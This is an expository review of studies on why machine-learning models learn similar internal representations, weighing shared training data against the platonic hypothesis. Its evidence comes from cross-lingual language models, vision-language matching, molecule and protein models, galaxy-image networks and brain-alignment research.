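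Mutual information also measures how predictable an effect is, not how large it is. If pairs with no overlap always scored 0.500 and pairs with full overlap always scored 0.501, mutual information would reach its maximum for two levels, even though the difference is negligible. The figures of 0.360 and 0.747 are easier to compare because they come from largely the same networks and datasets. They suggest that similarity depends more predictably on overlap when networks share whole classes or corpora than when they share only individual items. The slopes are more useful for judging how much each kind of overlap affects similarity.

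### From small networks to larger ones

The 2025 experiments ran on single graphics cards, and Li and colleagues say their networks were too small to support conclusions about today's production models. Both networks in a pair always had the same architecture, which removes one confounding factor, but the experiments don't show whether different architectures would respond to overlap in the same way. Most of the reported results also rely on CKA, which, the researchers note, has no established threshold for a strong match.

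Vu, Li and the same two colleagues have since extended the work to large language models and image-generating diffusion models in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They now claim, more cautiously, that overlap in data and task is "positively associated" with similarity in many of their settings. They report clear evidence for image and text classification but weaker trends for models that generate language. They also found that adversarial images, which are altered to fool one vision model, are more likely to fool another if the two models are similar.

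The weaker trend for language generation matters because the dispute over Common Crawl is mainly about models that generate language. If shared documents were the main reason these models are alike, one would expect overlap to affect them most. But the trend could also be weak because the models were already so similar that more overlap added little. This may have happened with the TinyStories models, whose CKA was about 0.97 at every level of overlap.

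### What comparisons of finished models can add

Instead of training new networks, researchers can compare models that developers have already released. These models are large and capable, but researchers can't control their training data. CLIP and DINOv2, for example, differ in their training images, their objective and whether they learned from captions, and any of these could explain a difference in their representations. To isolate the effect of data, researchers need models with the same architecture and objective but different training datasets. Few such models exist, and their datasets are often related. The standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, for instance, comes from a larger ImageNet collection that developers also use to train models.

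In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) studied how much such comparisons depend on the choice of test images. They computed the similarity of every pair of models on dataset A and again on dataset B, then correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that the pairs most alike on A are also most alike on B. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on photographs of places and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on photographs of flowers. Every score is 0.1 lower on the flowers, but the correlation is 1 because the differences between the pairs stay the same.

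The training objective strongly influenced this consistency. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over from one dataset to another better than those among image classifiers or models trained on images with text. One possible reason is that a classifier can discard whatever its labels do not require, as the networks that classified only shapes or digits seem to have done, so two classifiers may be similar on images that resemble their classes and differ on others. The result doesn't show that a self-supervised objective makes models converge, because the similarity between two self-supervised models could be perfectly consistent across datasets and still be low on all of them.

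The study implies that a similarity score measured on one familiar set of photographs may not hold for other images, especially for classifiers. For example, the Duke CIFAR-100 classifiers, which had no training items in common, scored 0.45 on new CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.57 on house numbers.

### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) split networks' representations into separate dimensions, each a direction along which images vary, because a single similarity score doesn't show which features two networks share. They examined hundreds of thousands of these dimensions and found that networks with varied architectures and tasks learn a common set of them.

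*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores 8,100 dimensions, 50 from each of 162 vision models, on how universal they are. The models share a set of universal dimensions that people can interpret. The researchers separated the effects of architecture, objective and training data, and found that none of the three explains universality by itself. Model size and performance do not explain it either.

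The finding on size and performance is a problem for the platonic hypothesis. If stronger models were approaching a common representation, one might expect universal dimensions to be more prominent in them. The comparison isn't exact, because Huh and colleagues measured the overall similarity of pairs of models, and two models can become more alike without gaining more universal dimensions.

The finding on training data and the Duke experiments, in which overlap did raise similarity, can both be right, partly because they measure different things. In the Duke experiments, similarity was already high with no overlap and rose gently as overlap increased. Universal dimensions are the features that models share despite their differences, so they probably correspond to the similarity that remains with no overlap, while shared items could add some agreement on the less universal features. The conclusion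 of the 162-model study is also only that training data doesn't account for the whole pattern, so overlap could still have some effect.

Increasing overlap from 30 to 70 per cent raises CKA by about 0.05 on the fitted line for CIFAR-100. An experiment that holds everything else constant can detect an effect this small, but it would be easy to miss when comparing finished models that also differ in objective, design and size.

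More importantly, a factor that hardly varies among the models cannot explain differences between them, even if it causes what they all share. The human-centric photography that Bosch and colleagues describe could be such a factor. Two collections of these photographs may have no picture in common and still lead to the same universal dimensions, because the photographers had similar interests. The 162-model study therefore makes it unlikely that the choice of photograph collection explains the common dimensions, but it does not rule out the photographers' shared habits as an explanation.

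### Satellite and cell images

To see whether such habits matter, researchers need to compare models trained on ordinary photographs with models trained on something else. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel and colleagues made this comparison with DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, but measured its similarity to the human brain instead of to other networks. They tested how well the model's activity predicted the brain's responses to the same images, and varied the training length, model size and type of training image.

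All three made a difference. After about 0.7 per cent of training, the order of the model's layers was already halfway to matching the order in which brain responses occur. The match with individual brain regions took longer to develop, especially in regions far from V1, the first visual area of the cortex (the correlation between distance and delay was 0.91). Larger models came to match the brain faster and predicted responses in higher-level regions more accurately.

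Raugel and colleagues compared models trained on human-centred photographs, satellite images and images of cells. The model trained on human-centred photographs best predicted activity in both V1 and IFSa, a region in the prefrontal cortex. They suggest this is because such photographs, unlike satellite and cell images, resemble what human brains have been exposed to.

The type of data can therefore matter a good deal when it varies this widely, which supports the explanation given above for the 162-model result. It is still unclear whether selection or content was responsible, because the training images differed both in who had chosen the view and in what they showed. Satellite images contain no faces, chairs or dogs large enough to recognise. The study also compared each model with the brain, so its results do not show how closely a model trained on satellite images resembles one trained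 on ordinary photographs.

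## Language models trained on different languages

English and Chinese web pages have almost no text in common, so researchers can test the effect of shared documents by comparing language models that were each trained on a single language, using the kind of data developers actually use. Several studies have found such models quite similar, which suggests that shared documents are not the main cause of the similarity. The actual cause is harder to identify because much of the web exists in translation, and a translated page can have the same content as the original without sharing any of its wording.

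### Separate models for five Wikipedias

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained separate models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese Wikipedia text. The models followed the design of BERT, which learns by guessing missing words. The researchers used 10,000 translated sentences to fit rotations between the models' representations, then searched for the translations of other sentences among their nearest neighbours. They called the results surprisingly good, though a system that had learned from millions of translated pairs did better. The representations were also more similar, as measured by CKA, than those of networks with random weights, and they were most similar in the early layers and between closely related languages.

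Wikipedia's editions cover many of the same people, places and events, so these models may have learned from similar articles. The team examined this in a different kind of model, which learns two languages at once. They kept the English Wikipedia but replaced the other language's Wikipedia with Common Crawl text. They then trained the models further on English tasks and tested them on the same tasks in the other language. The replacement lowered scores by 1.4 points on logical inference, 2.5 on grammatical analysis and 6.2 on recognising names. Matching articles therefore seem to help only a little. However, using the same parameters for both languages may align their representations whatever the text, and the team measured performance rather than similarity.

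*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also found a common structure in BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French. It used the models to predict brain activity in people who each heard the same story in one of the three languages, and concluded that the listeners' concepts were at least partly shared.

### Nine languages and 36 pairs

The most thorough study so far is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026). It used models from a collection covering 350 languages, described in *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024). Each of the main models has 125 million parameters and its own vocabulary, and was trained on the equivalent of 1,000 megabytes of English text. Text sizes are adjusted for each language because writing systems differ in how much storage they need. Khmer, for example, takes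 almost four times as many bytes as English for the same content.

Zhou and colleagues compared models of English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese, which form 36 pairs. To check that each model had learned only one language, they ran a language detector on 5,000 lines from each training corpus. It labelled at most 0.1 per cent of the lines from any of the eight non-English corpora as English. At that rate, a corpus would contain about 1 MB of English text, less than the smallest training set in the study (5 MB).

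The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language. They represented each sentence by averaging its token vectors, with more weight on later tokens because, in a left-to-right model, those vectors draw on more of the sentence. They computed CKA between the models' last layers, then shuffled the order of one language's sentences and recomputed CKA to find the chance level.

| Test | CKA, matched translations | CKA, shuffled sentences |
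|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Tatoeba | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| OPUS | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| BouQUET | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| FLORES, individual words | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The first four rows are averages for whole sentences from four collections of translations. The FLORES scores for each language pair in the paper's appendix average about 0.80 for matched sentences and 0.24 for shuffled ones. These averages differ slightly from those in the main table, but the gap is large in both. Matched sentences scored higher than shuffled ones for every pair of languages. English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic scored 0.39 to 0.58 above the shuffled level.

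Some of the gap might come from features that often survive translation and take no understanding to detect, such as sentence length and numbers. Shuffling breaks these matches too, so the control cannot remove their effect. But such features would probably raise similarity almost as much for a poorly trained model as for a good one, and similarity rose at each step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models also grew, from 39 to 125 million parameters, but only between 10 and 100 MB. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from learning.

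The same pattern appeared in five larger models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) that separate groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Their average CKA was 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the Goldfish recipe, but it is a weaker test of data overlap because the language check covered only the Goldfish corpora. The Italian model, Minerva, was trained on both English and Italian text. Without it, the average for matched sentences across the remaining six pairs is 0.70.

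### Finding a sentence's translation by rotation

CKA gives most weight to the largest differences between sentences, so two models could score highly just by separating the same broad topics. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether rotating one model's vectors could match individual sentences to their translations in the other. They fitted a rotation for each pair of Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences, then used it to find the translations of about 1,000 others. The nearest vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. Two maps that were more flexible than a rotation, one of them a small neural network, were correct about 81 per cent of the time.

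The match is still far from exact. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the error left after rotation was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target vectors in the middle of the network, where the search worked best. Most of this error lay outside the directions in which the target model's sentences varied most. The models share their main directions and differ in many of those along which sentences vary less, much as vision and language models do. Finding the right sentence among a thousand requires the two representations to agree on more than broad topics, but not in every detail.

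### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a German model could use information from an English one. Suppose the English prompt asks about Japan and the German prompt asks about Italy. The test has four steps.

1. Give the English model "The capital of Japan is" and record the vectors that its layers produce at the last token of "Japan".
2. Rotate each vector into the German model's space, using the rotations already fitted on translated sentences.
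3. Give the German model "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist". At the last token of "Italien", replace its own vectors with the rotated ones, from a chosen layer up to the last.
4. Check whether the German model now gives "Tokio" a higher probability than it did before the replacement.

The replacement happens at the country's name, so the German model still has to carry the information forward to the point where it predicts the capital. There is one trial for each ordered pair of 30 countries, or 870 in total. The researchers repeated the test with French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models in place of the German one.

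Across the five languages, the rotated English vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of trials. The receiving model's own vectors for the new country, which set a practical ceiling, succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. German had the highest rates on both measures. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the English model's succeeded about half the time, and English vectors without the rotation succeeded less often.

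These rates come from the layer at which the replacement worked best for each language, so they are slightly inflated. For German, the team also fixed the starting layer in advance and tried other kinds of fact.

| Fact | Trials | German model's own vectors | Rotated English vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
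| City of a landmark | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Author of a work | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

The rotated vectors did better than the random ones for every kind of fact, and the difference was clear in the four larger sets. In the two smallest sets, the rotated vectors also did better than the German model's own vectors, probably because of noise.

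According to the paper's abstract, the replacement "flips the prediction to the English model's answer in most cases". The measure doesn't show this, because a trial counts as a success if "Tokio" becomes more probable at all, even if "Rom" remains the likelier answer. These rates therefore can't be compared with the 41 per cent in the earlier test by Cheng and colleagues, which counted answers that changed as intended. The paper also lacks a control for the possibility that any country's vector would weaken the link to Rome and make other capitals, including Tokyo, more probable. A rotated vector for a third country would have tested this, but random vectors do not, because they don't represent a country.

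Even so, it is striking that a rotation fitted on whole sentences carries any usable information about a single word between models with no shared vocabulary. This comparison is also a better way to judge the effect of data than the test by Cheng and colleagues, because English and German models cannot both have memorised the same sentence about France, although they may have been trained on translations of it.

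### Where the training text came from

Chang and colleagues built the Goldfish corpora mainly from public collections. The basic mixture includes OSCAR, which is filtered from Common Crawl, along with Wikipedia, translations of the Bible, Tatoeba's translated example sentences, and data from No Language Left Behind, a machine-translation project. If a language still had less than 1,000 MB, they added Glot500, which includes several sets of translated sentences, and MADLAD-400, which comes from Common Crawl. They removed repeated passages only within each language, so a page and its translation could both remain.

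The nine models therefore learned from the same kinds of sources, and some of those sources consist of translations. The language check would not detect the translations, because a Hindi translation of an English article is still in Hindi.

Leaked test sentences can be ruled out as the cause of the similarity. Chang and colleagues excluded the FLORES sentences from training, and in 98 per cent of the languages they checked, fewer than 10 of the roughly 2,000 sentences appeared in the training text by accident. Tatoeba was in both the training mixture and the tests. If the models had become similar by learning translations of the test sentences, Tatoeba should have scored higher than FLORES, but it scored slightly lower.

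### How much of the web is translated

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much web text has a translation elsewhere on the web. It used sentence pairs from an automatic search of 32 Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. At least 9.4 per cent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones had a match in another language. These figures are rough because the search may have missed some translations and paired some short sentences by coincidence.

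They are still high enough to suggest a hidden form of document overlap. For the Goldfish models, though, its direct effect is probably small, because a 1,000 MB corpus contains so little of the web. It has about 200 million English tokens, while FineWeb has 15 trillion. Even if the English corpus were a random hundredth of all English web text, which is a generous assumption, and every one of those French sentences had an English version, fewer than 2 in 1,000 French sentences would have their counterpart in the English model's corpus. The true share could be higher for text from Wikipedia or the Bible, since those sources are much smaller than the web, but it would have to be far higher for translated copies to explain a CKA of 0.78.

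Translation can also make models similar even when the training data doesn't include both a page and its translation. Thompson and colleagues found that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in languages with few resources. Much of it seems to start as cheap English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which websites translate into many languages to earn advertising money. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 per cent of English sentences with a match in one other language, but 40.1 per cent of those found in eight or more languages in total. A model trained on such text in Swahili or Amharic learns partly from what English-language publishers chose to write, so its similarity to an English model is poor evidence that two separate communities describe the world alike. The translation software may also have left its own patterns in the text, which the new model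 would then inherit from an earlier model.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentences placed beside their translations made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the data, depending on the model. By the end of training, representations of English and Finnish sentences were about equally similar in all four models, and much more similar than in an untrained one. Training on paired translations is evidently not necessary for this similarity.

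This experiment doesn't show whether translated content matters when the two versions appear separately. To keep the subject matter constant, Leino and Tiedemann took 5 per cent of every model's text from the same collection of translations, including the model trained without pairs. Each model also learned both languages together, so it had shared parameters to align them. A better test of the Goldfish result would be to train a separate model for each language, using only text that people originally wrote in that language.

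### Why models of similar languages are more alike

Zhou and colleagues found that the best predictor of similarity between models was syntactic distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in features such as word order. Its rank correlation with CKA was −0.64, so models tended to be less alike when their languages had less similar grammar. This counts against the idea that models are similar only because all languages describe the same world, since in that case grammar should make little difference.

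| What the researchers compared with CKA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | −0.64 |
| Distance between where the languages are spoken | −0.44 |
| Models' average error in predicting text | −0.43 |
| Distance in the family tree of languages | −0.37 |
| Difference in speech sounds | −0.12 (not significant) |

Models with lower prediction error tended to be more alike, which fits the platonic hypothesis. Syntactic distance explained a further 19 per cent of the variation in CKA after the researchers accounted for prediction error. They conclude that alignment can come from the structure of language as well as from the world it describes, which goes beyond the original hypothesis.

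Grammar may affect the scores because a model has to represent word order and agreement to predict the next word. Languages with similar rules should therefore lead to similar representations, even for text about different things. The measure may add to this effect because it gives more weight to later tokens. Japanese puts the verb at the end of a sentence, while English usually puts it before the object, so the weighted average emphasises different parts of the same message in each language. But the plain average in the appendix ranks the language pairs in much the same order, so the weighting cannot be the whole explanation.

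Syntactic distance may also partly reflect how often people choose to write about the same things. English, French, German and Spanish have similar grammar, but their speakers also share much of their history, news and popular culture, and often translate one another's books. Zhou and colleagues note that the distances are correlated and don't try to separate them. The 36 language pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independent pairs would, because each of the nine languages appears in eight of them.

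Even the size of the difference is uncertain. The main text gives a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, while the appendix gives 0.85 and 0.77, which makes the gap less than half as large. Grammar is evidently not the only influence, since Chinese and Japanese score 0.83 in the appendix, as high as many pairs of European languages, despite belonging to different families and ordering their words differently.

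### Which explanations survive

These results count heavily against document overlap as the main cause of similarity between language models. The Goldfish models for different languages had almost no training text in common, and their corpora probably contained too few translated copies to make up for that. Shared documents may still add some similarity, since an English model trained on 1,000 MB was more similar to an English model trained on 100 MB than to any model of another language. But overlapping samples, English grammar and the habits of English writers could each explain that extra similarity.

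Shared selection remains a good explanation. Li and colleagues found that small models became much more alike when they learned from the same type of text than when they only shared passages. The Goldfish corpora draw on similar types of text in every language. People who write web pages and encyclopaedia articles in Hindi, German and Arabic cover many of the same subjects and leave out many of the same obvious facts. Translation also spreads one community's choices about what to write to others.

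The structure of the world explains the results about equally well. Tokyo is the capital of Japan in every language, and a model needs facts like this to predict text well. Models become more similar with more training data, as Huh and colleagues would expect, but more data also teaches a model more about what people tend to write about. Changing the language removes the shared wording, but the texts still describe the same world and cover many of the same topics that people choose to write about.

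## Images, molecules and brains

Comparing languages cannot remove the influence of human choice, so systems that learn from something other than written text are a harder test of the shared-data explanation. Researchers have compared vision networks trained without captions, models of molecules, networks that process images of galaxies, and brains.

### Matching pictures to words without examples

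If a vision model and a language model arrange things in the same way, the arrangement alone should reveal which pictures go with which words. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. For each class of object, such as dogs, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases. They then measured the distances between classes within each model and searched for the pairing π that makes the two sets of distances most alike:

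best π = argmin over π of Σᵢⱼ ( d_image(i, j) − d_text(π(i), π(j)) )²

Suppose three unlabelled groups of photographs, P, Q and R, have distances of 1 between P and Q, 5 between P and R, and 6 between Q and R. In the language model, "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, "cat" and "aeroplane" 5, and "dog" and "aeroplane" 6. Pairing P with "cat", Q with "dog" and R with "aeroplane" gives a mismatch of zero. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it to 2 (counting each pair of classes once), while swapping "cat" and "aeroplane" raises it to 50. The method therefore easily confuses similar classes, and it cannot tell two classes apart when their distances to every other class match.

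Ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, gave the best results, matching 80 per cent of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses photographs from ImageNet. Random pairing would get 10 per cent right. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles, so a method that could only separate animals from vehicles would average 20 per cent. The two kinds of model must therefore have finer relations in common as well. However, accuracy depended heavily on the sample of photographs. In another test with DINOv2 on CIFAR-10, it averaged about 70 per cent but varied by some 24 points either way between samples.

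Averaging makes the task easier by removing the differences among photographs of the same class. For problems with more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues also selected the sets of classes whose distances matched best under the correct pairing, which requires knowing the answer. Even on these sets, accuracy was high mainly for fewer than 40 classes and fell as they added more. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, usually did best on the larger sets.

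In another, more realistic task, an algorithm sorted unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters and matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best combination of models, given no labelled pictures, labelled 51.1 per cent of the photographs correctly. This is poor for a classifier but far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

DINOv2 learned from no text, so shared documents cannot explain these matches, but shared selection still can. People chose the ten everyday categories, and DINOv2's training images were distributed similarly to those in ImageNet, which people organised by nouns. Some of the agreement is present before any learning. When the researchers compared captions with raw pixel values, or with the vectors of an untrained network, the correct pairing still scored higher than shuffled ones, though much lower than with trained networks. The researchers suggest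 that photographs of related things tend to have similar colours, such as the green of the landscapes behind many animals.

### Web images without their captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the images from 2 billion web image-text pairs, discarding the text. They trained the models with the DINOv2 method and measured their similarity to two Llama 3.1 language models using Wikipedia images and captions, as Huh and colleagues did. Similarity rose when the training images were more diverse and when the model processed more of them. It rose only slightly with model size.

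Comparing the smallest new model with the original DINOv2 of the same design shows the effect of diversity. Both processed about 2 billion images during training, but the original saw 142 million images about 13 times each, while the new one saw 2 billion different images once. The new model was more similar to Llama. The platonic hypothesis predicts this because a more varied collection shows more of the world. The shared-data explanation predicts it too, because the new images all came from web pages where someone had published them with text, and Llama learned from web text.

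The largest gains in similarity to Llama came from raising the number of images seen in training from 2 billion to 8 billion. The collection held only 2 billion images, so the model must have gone through it about four times. It became more similar to Llama by fitting the same web images more closely. The gain could come from learning more about the things in the pictures or about people's habits in publishing them.

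Images used without captions can also contain language. Fan and colleagues used another model to search the images for writing and found it in about half of them, on items such as labels, signs and diagrams. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on only those images, its average score on questions about charts and text in images rose from 26.8 to 33.2. A model trained on only the 1.3 per cent of images that showed charts, tables or documents scored 40.4, higher than the 36.1 scored by a CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection with captions. Vision networks can evidently learn something about written words from pixels, so a cleaner comparison with language models would use a network trained on images that contain no writing.

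### Molecules as strings and as shapes

Caption writers choose what to mention and often omit the obvious, a habit called reporting bias. This bias has little effect on a comparison between models that read molecules as strings and models that read them as the positions of atoms in space, because the strings follow fixed rules. The SMILES notation, for example, includes every non-hydrogen atom in a molecule. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms implied.

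Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, as part of a study of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They gave the models up to 50,000 small molecules from the QM9 database and measured similarity with a version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours. String models and coordinate models were less similar to each other than to models of their own kind. The scores between the two kinds were still higher than the best that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models, but scores from such different test sets are hard to compare.

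The researchers attribute the similarity to how much information the two formats share. A string specifies which atoms are bonded to which. QM9 contains molecules close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds largely determine where the atoms sit. The string and the coordinates are therefore nearly complete descriptions of the same molecule, which comes close to the condition required by Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument.

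The similarity between string models and coordinate models is some of the best evidence against document overlap. The string models learned from the molecule catalogues PubChem and ZINC. The Orb models, which were among the coordinate models most similar to them, learned from simulations of solid materials. The two groups therefore had different training databases as well as different formats.

It is less clear how much physics the models share. Both formats name the elements, so two models could place molecules with the same composition close together without learning how atoms interact. The MIT team removed the effect of composition when they ranked models by their energy predictions, but their similarity scores include it. Given the same strings, general-purpose language models, including Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, were about as similar to the coordinate models as specialised string models were.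 The general-purpose models may have learned chemistry from the internet, or much of the similarity may come from simple features of the strings.

Protein models given amino acid sequences and those given folded structures were nearly twice as similar to each other as the best string and coordinate models for small molecules. The researchers connect this to evidence that large sequence models learn how proteins fold. However, the study lists two of the models, ESM3 and ProstT5, under both sequences and structures, with the same size and databases each time. Some of the protein scores may therefore compare a single model's responses to two formats, which is weaker evidence of convergence than a match between separate models.

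### How scientific databases shape similarity

Scientific models may learn little from web pages, but many share other training data. The MIT study lists more than 30 trained models that read atomic coordinates, and all but four learned from at least one of two collections of simulated materials, OMat24 and MPTrj. All but one of the dedicated string models used PubChem, and the exception used a separate molecular dataset. Most of the protein models used UniRef50, a database of sequences, and several used the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures.

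Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that training data influence representations more than architecture does when the inputs are familiar. On materials like those in the training data, models with different architectures but the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture but different datasets. For instance, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EqV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPTrj.

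Shared training data complicates the evidence for convergence among models of materials. Models that predicted the energies of OMat24 materials more accurately were more similar to UMA Medium, the best model, and the researchers suggest that they were learning a common representation of physical reality. But UMA was also trained on OMat24. Training on OMat24 should make other models both better at predicting its energies and more similar to UMA, whether or not it brings them closer to reality. The trend also appears among models of one family that differ only in size, so differences in data can't be the whole explanation, but the larger models may be coming closer to the best fit for a shared database.

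MACE-OFF is an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation bore little resemblance to those of the other good models. It was the only coordinate model in the study trained on SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, and its representation also differed from that of a MACE model with a very similar architecture that was trained on materials. The MIT team suggest that MACE-OFF found a narrower solution, since an Orb model did much better on a broader chemical test. Even so, MACE-OFF had different training data and achieved good results with a different representation, as the shared-data explanation predicts.

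Most of the training energies came from density functional theory, a family of approximate methods for calculating how electrons behave. If the calculations are wrong in the same way across a database, models can also agree closely by learning the same error. MACE-OFF was trained on different molecules from the other models, and its training energies came from a different variety of density functional theory.

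The pattern reversed on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers gave the materials models larger and more complex molecules from the OMol25 collection, models with the same architecture were most alike, and their training data mattered less. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly and learned similar, incomplete representations. By global measures, the models' representations were more alike for these molecules than for familiar materials. *Convergence Without Understanding* found something comparable in language models, which were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. Networks can evidently become similar because they all fail to represent the same differences between inputs.

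### Galaxies and networks trained on photographs

Astronomers often observe the same galaxy with several instruments. No caption writer or web photographer chooses these views, although astronomers still decide where to point the telescope and which galaxies to keep in a catalogue. In *The Platonic Universe* (2025, revised 2026), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues used such observations to compare eleven families of networks, only two of which had been trained substantially on astronomical data. The test set paired optical images from a camera on the Subaru telescope with infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, with images from another optical survey, and with spectra, which record the brightness of a galaxy's light at each wavelength.

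The researchers first tested how well a linear formula could use a network's vectors to predict three properties of a galaxy: the mass of its stars, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance). Larger networks generally gave better predictions. Networks that gave better predictions also shared more nearest neighbours between two views of the same galaxies, as measured by mKNN.

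The same network processed both the infrared and optical images, so that result mainly shows how consistently a single network represents a galaxy. The spectra are a better test of convergence because they were processed by a separate network, Specformer, which had not been trained on images. The image networks that captured more physics still shared more neighbours with Specformer. Borrell and colleagues argue that this agreement must come from the galaxies' physical properties, because spectra and images have almost no low-level statistics in common.

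Document overlap cannot explain why an image network groups galaxies as a spectrum network does, and it is hard to see how people's habits in photographing food and pets could. But a redder galaxy has both a redder image and a redder spectrum, so the two networks might agree just because both preserve colour. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 models in a follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. When they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, most of the agreement about which galaxies are neighbours remained.

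They also found that agreement disappeared when they replaced the networks' vectors with random numbers. This test does not measure how much agreement an untrained network would produce when given the real images. Schnaus and colleagues found that untrained networks roughly preserve the distances between photographs, so an untrained network would be a useful baseline for galaxies too.

Surprisingly, AstroPT, which was trained only on galaxy images, followed the same trends as networks trained on everyday photographs, both in its predictions and in its similarity to other networks. General visual features, such as edges, textures and colour gradients, may be enough for much of this task. That would fit the older experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, in which the early layers of networks trained on different photographs were almost interchangeable.

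The DINOv3 family was an exception to the trend with size. Its smaller networks were trained to imitate one large teacher network. Among these students, the larger ones were generally more similar to the teacher but less similar to networks from other families, even though they predicted physical properties at least as well. Imitation may not be the only cause, because the checkpoints also differ in other aspects of training, and the study excluded DINOv3 from its later tests. Still, the pattern suggests that a network can converge on a particular model instead of a representation common to all good ones, as the inheritance explanation would predict.

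Similarity measured by CKA mostly did not rise with the networks' knowledge of physics. Borrell and colleagues interpret this as support for the Aristotelian view from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks share neighbourhoods but not a global layout. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the original evidence for that view. They argue that the trend in CKA can vanish because of how researchers calibrate the highest score across many pairs of layers. This objection does not obviously apply to the galaxy study, which used one layer of each network, chosen in advance.

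### Similar neighbours without a common formula

Duraphe and colleagues asked whether networks that represent the same galaxies as similar also encode physical properties in the same way. All 139 combinations of model and survey they tested showed more agreement about neighbours in at least one layer than chance would produce, even after allowing for the search across layers. Agreement did not increase with model size, contrary to the platonic prediction and to the general trend that Borrell and colleagues had reported.

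In the stricter test, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict redshift from a network's vectors for images from one telescope, then applied it unchanged to the same network's vectors for images from the other. The formula predicted redshift fairly well for images from the same telescope, with an average R² of 0.50. Across telescopes, every R² was negative, with a median of −1.43, so the predictions were worse than giving every galaxy the average redshift. Yet all 31 models in this test had significant agreement about neighbours in their final layers.

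These negative scores show that the vectors are not interchangeable, but the predictions may still carry information. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 1, 2 and 3, and the transferred formula gives 3, 4 and 5. The order and spacing are correct, but R² is −5 because every value is too high by 2. Such a shift is plausible because optical and infrared images look different. Fitting a rotation and an offset between the two sets of vectors, as Cheng and colleagues did for language models, would show how much of the error this simple correction could remove.

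The study therefore supports a limited kind of convergence. Two networks can both represent a pair of galaxies as similar while encoding redshift in different directions. In all eight comparisons, layers selected for how well they matched the two views of a galaxy predicted physical properties less accurately than layers selected for predicting those properties.

### Language models and brain scans

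Brains learn from experience and are not trained on Common Crawl. Huh and colleagues cited similarities between networks and brains as support for their hypothesis. Much of the later research on language uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025.

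In 22 of these studies, researchers gave a person and a model the same material and fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the person's brain responses. A model scored higher when the predicted responses correlated more closely with the real ones. Fitting a linear map is more like stitching than fitting a rotation, so a high score shows that the model contains information useful for predicting brain responses, but not that the model and the brain have the same geometry.

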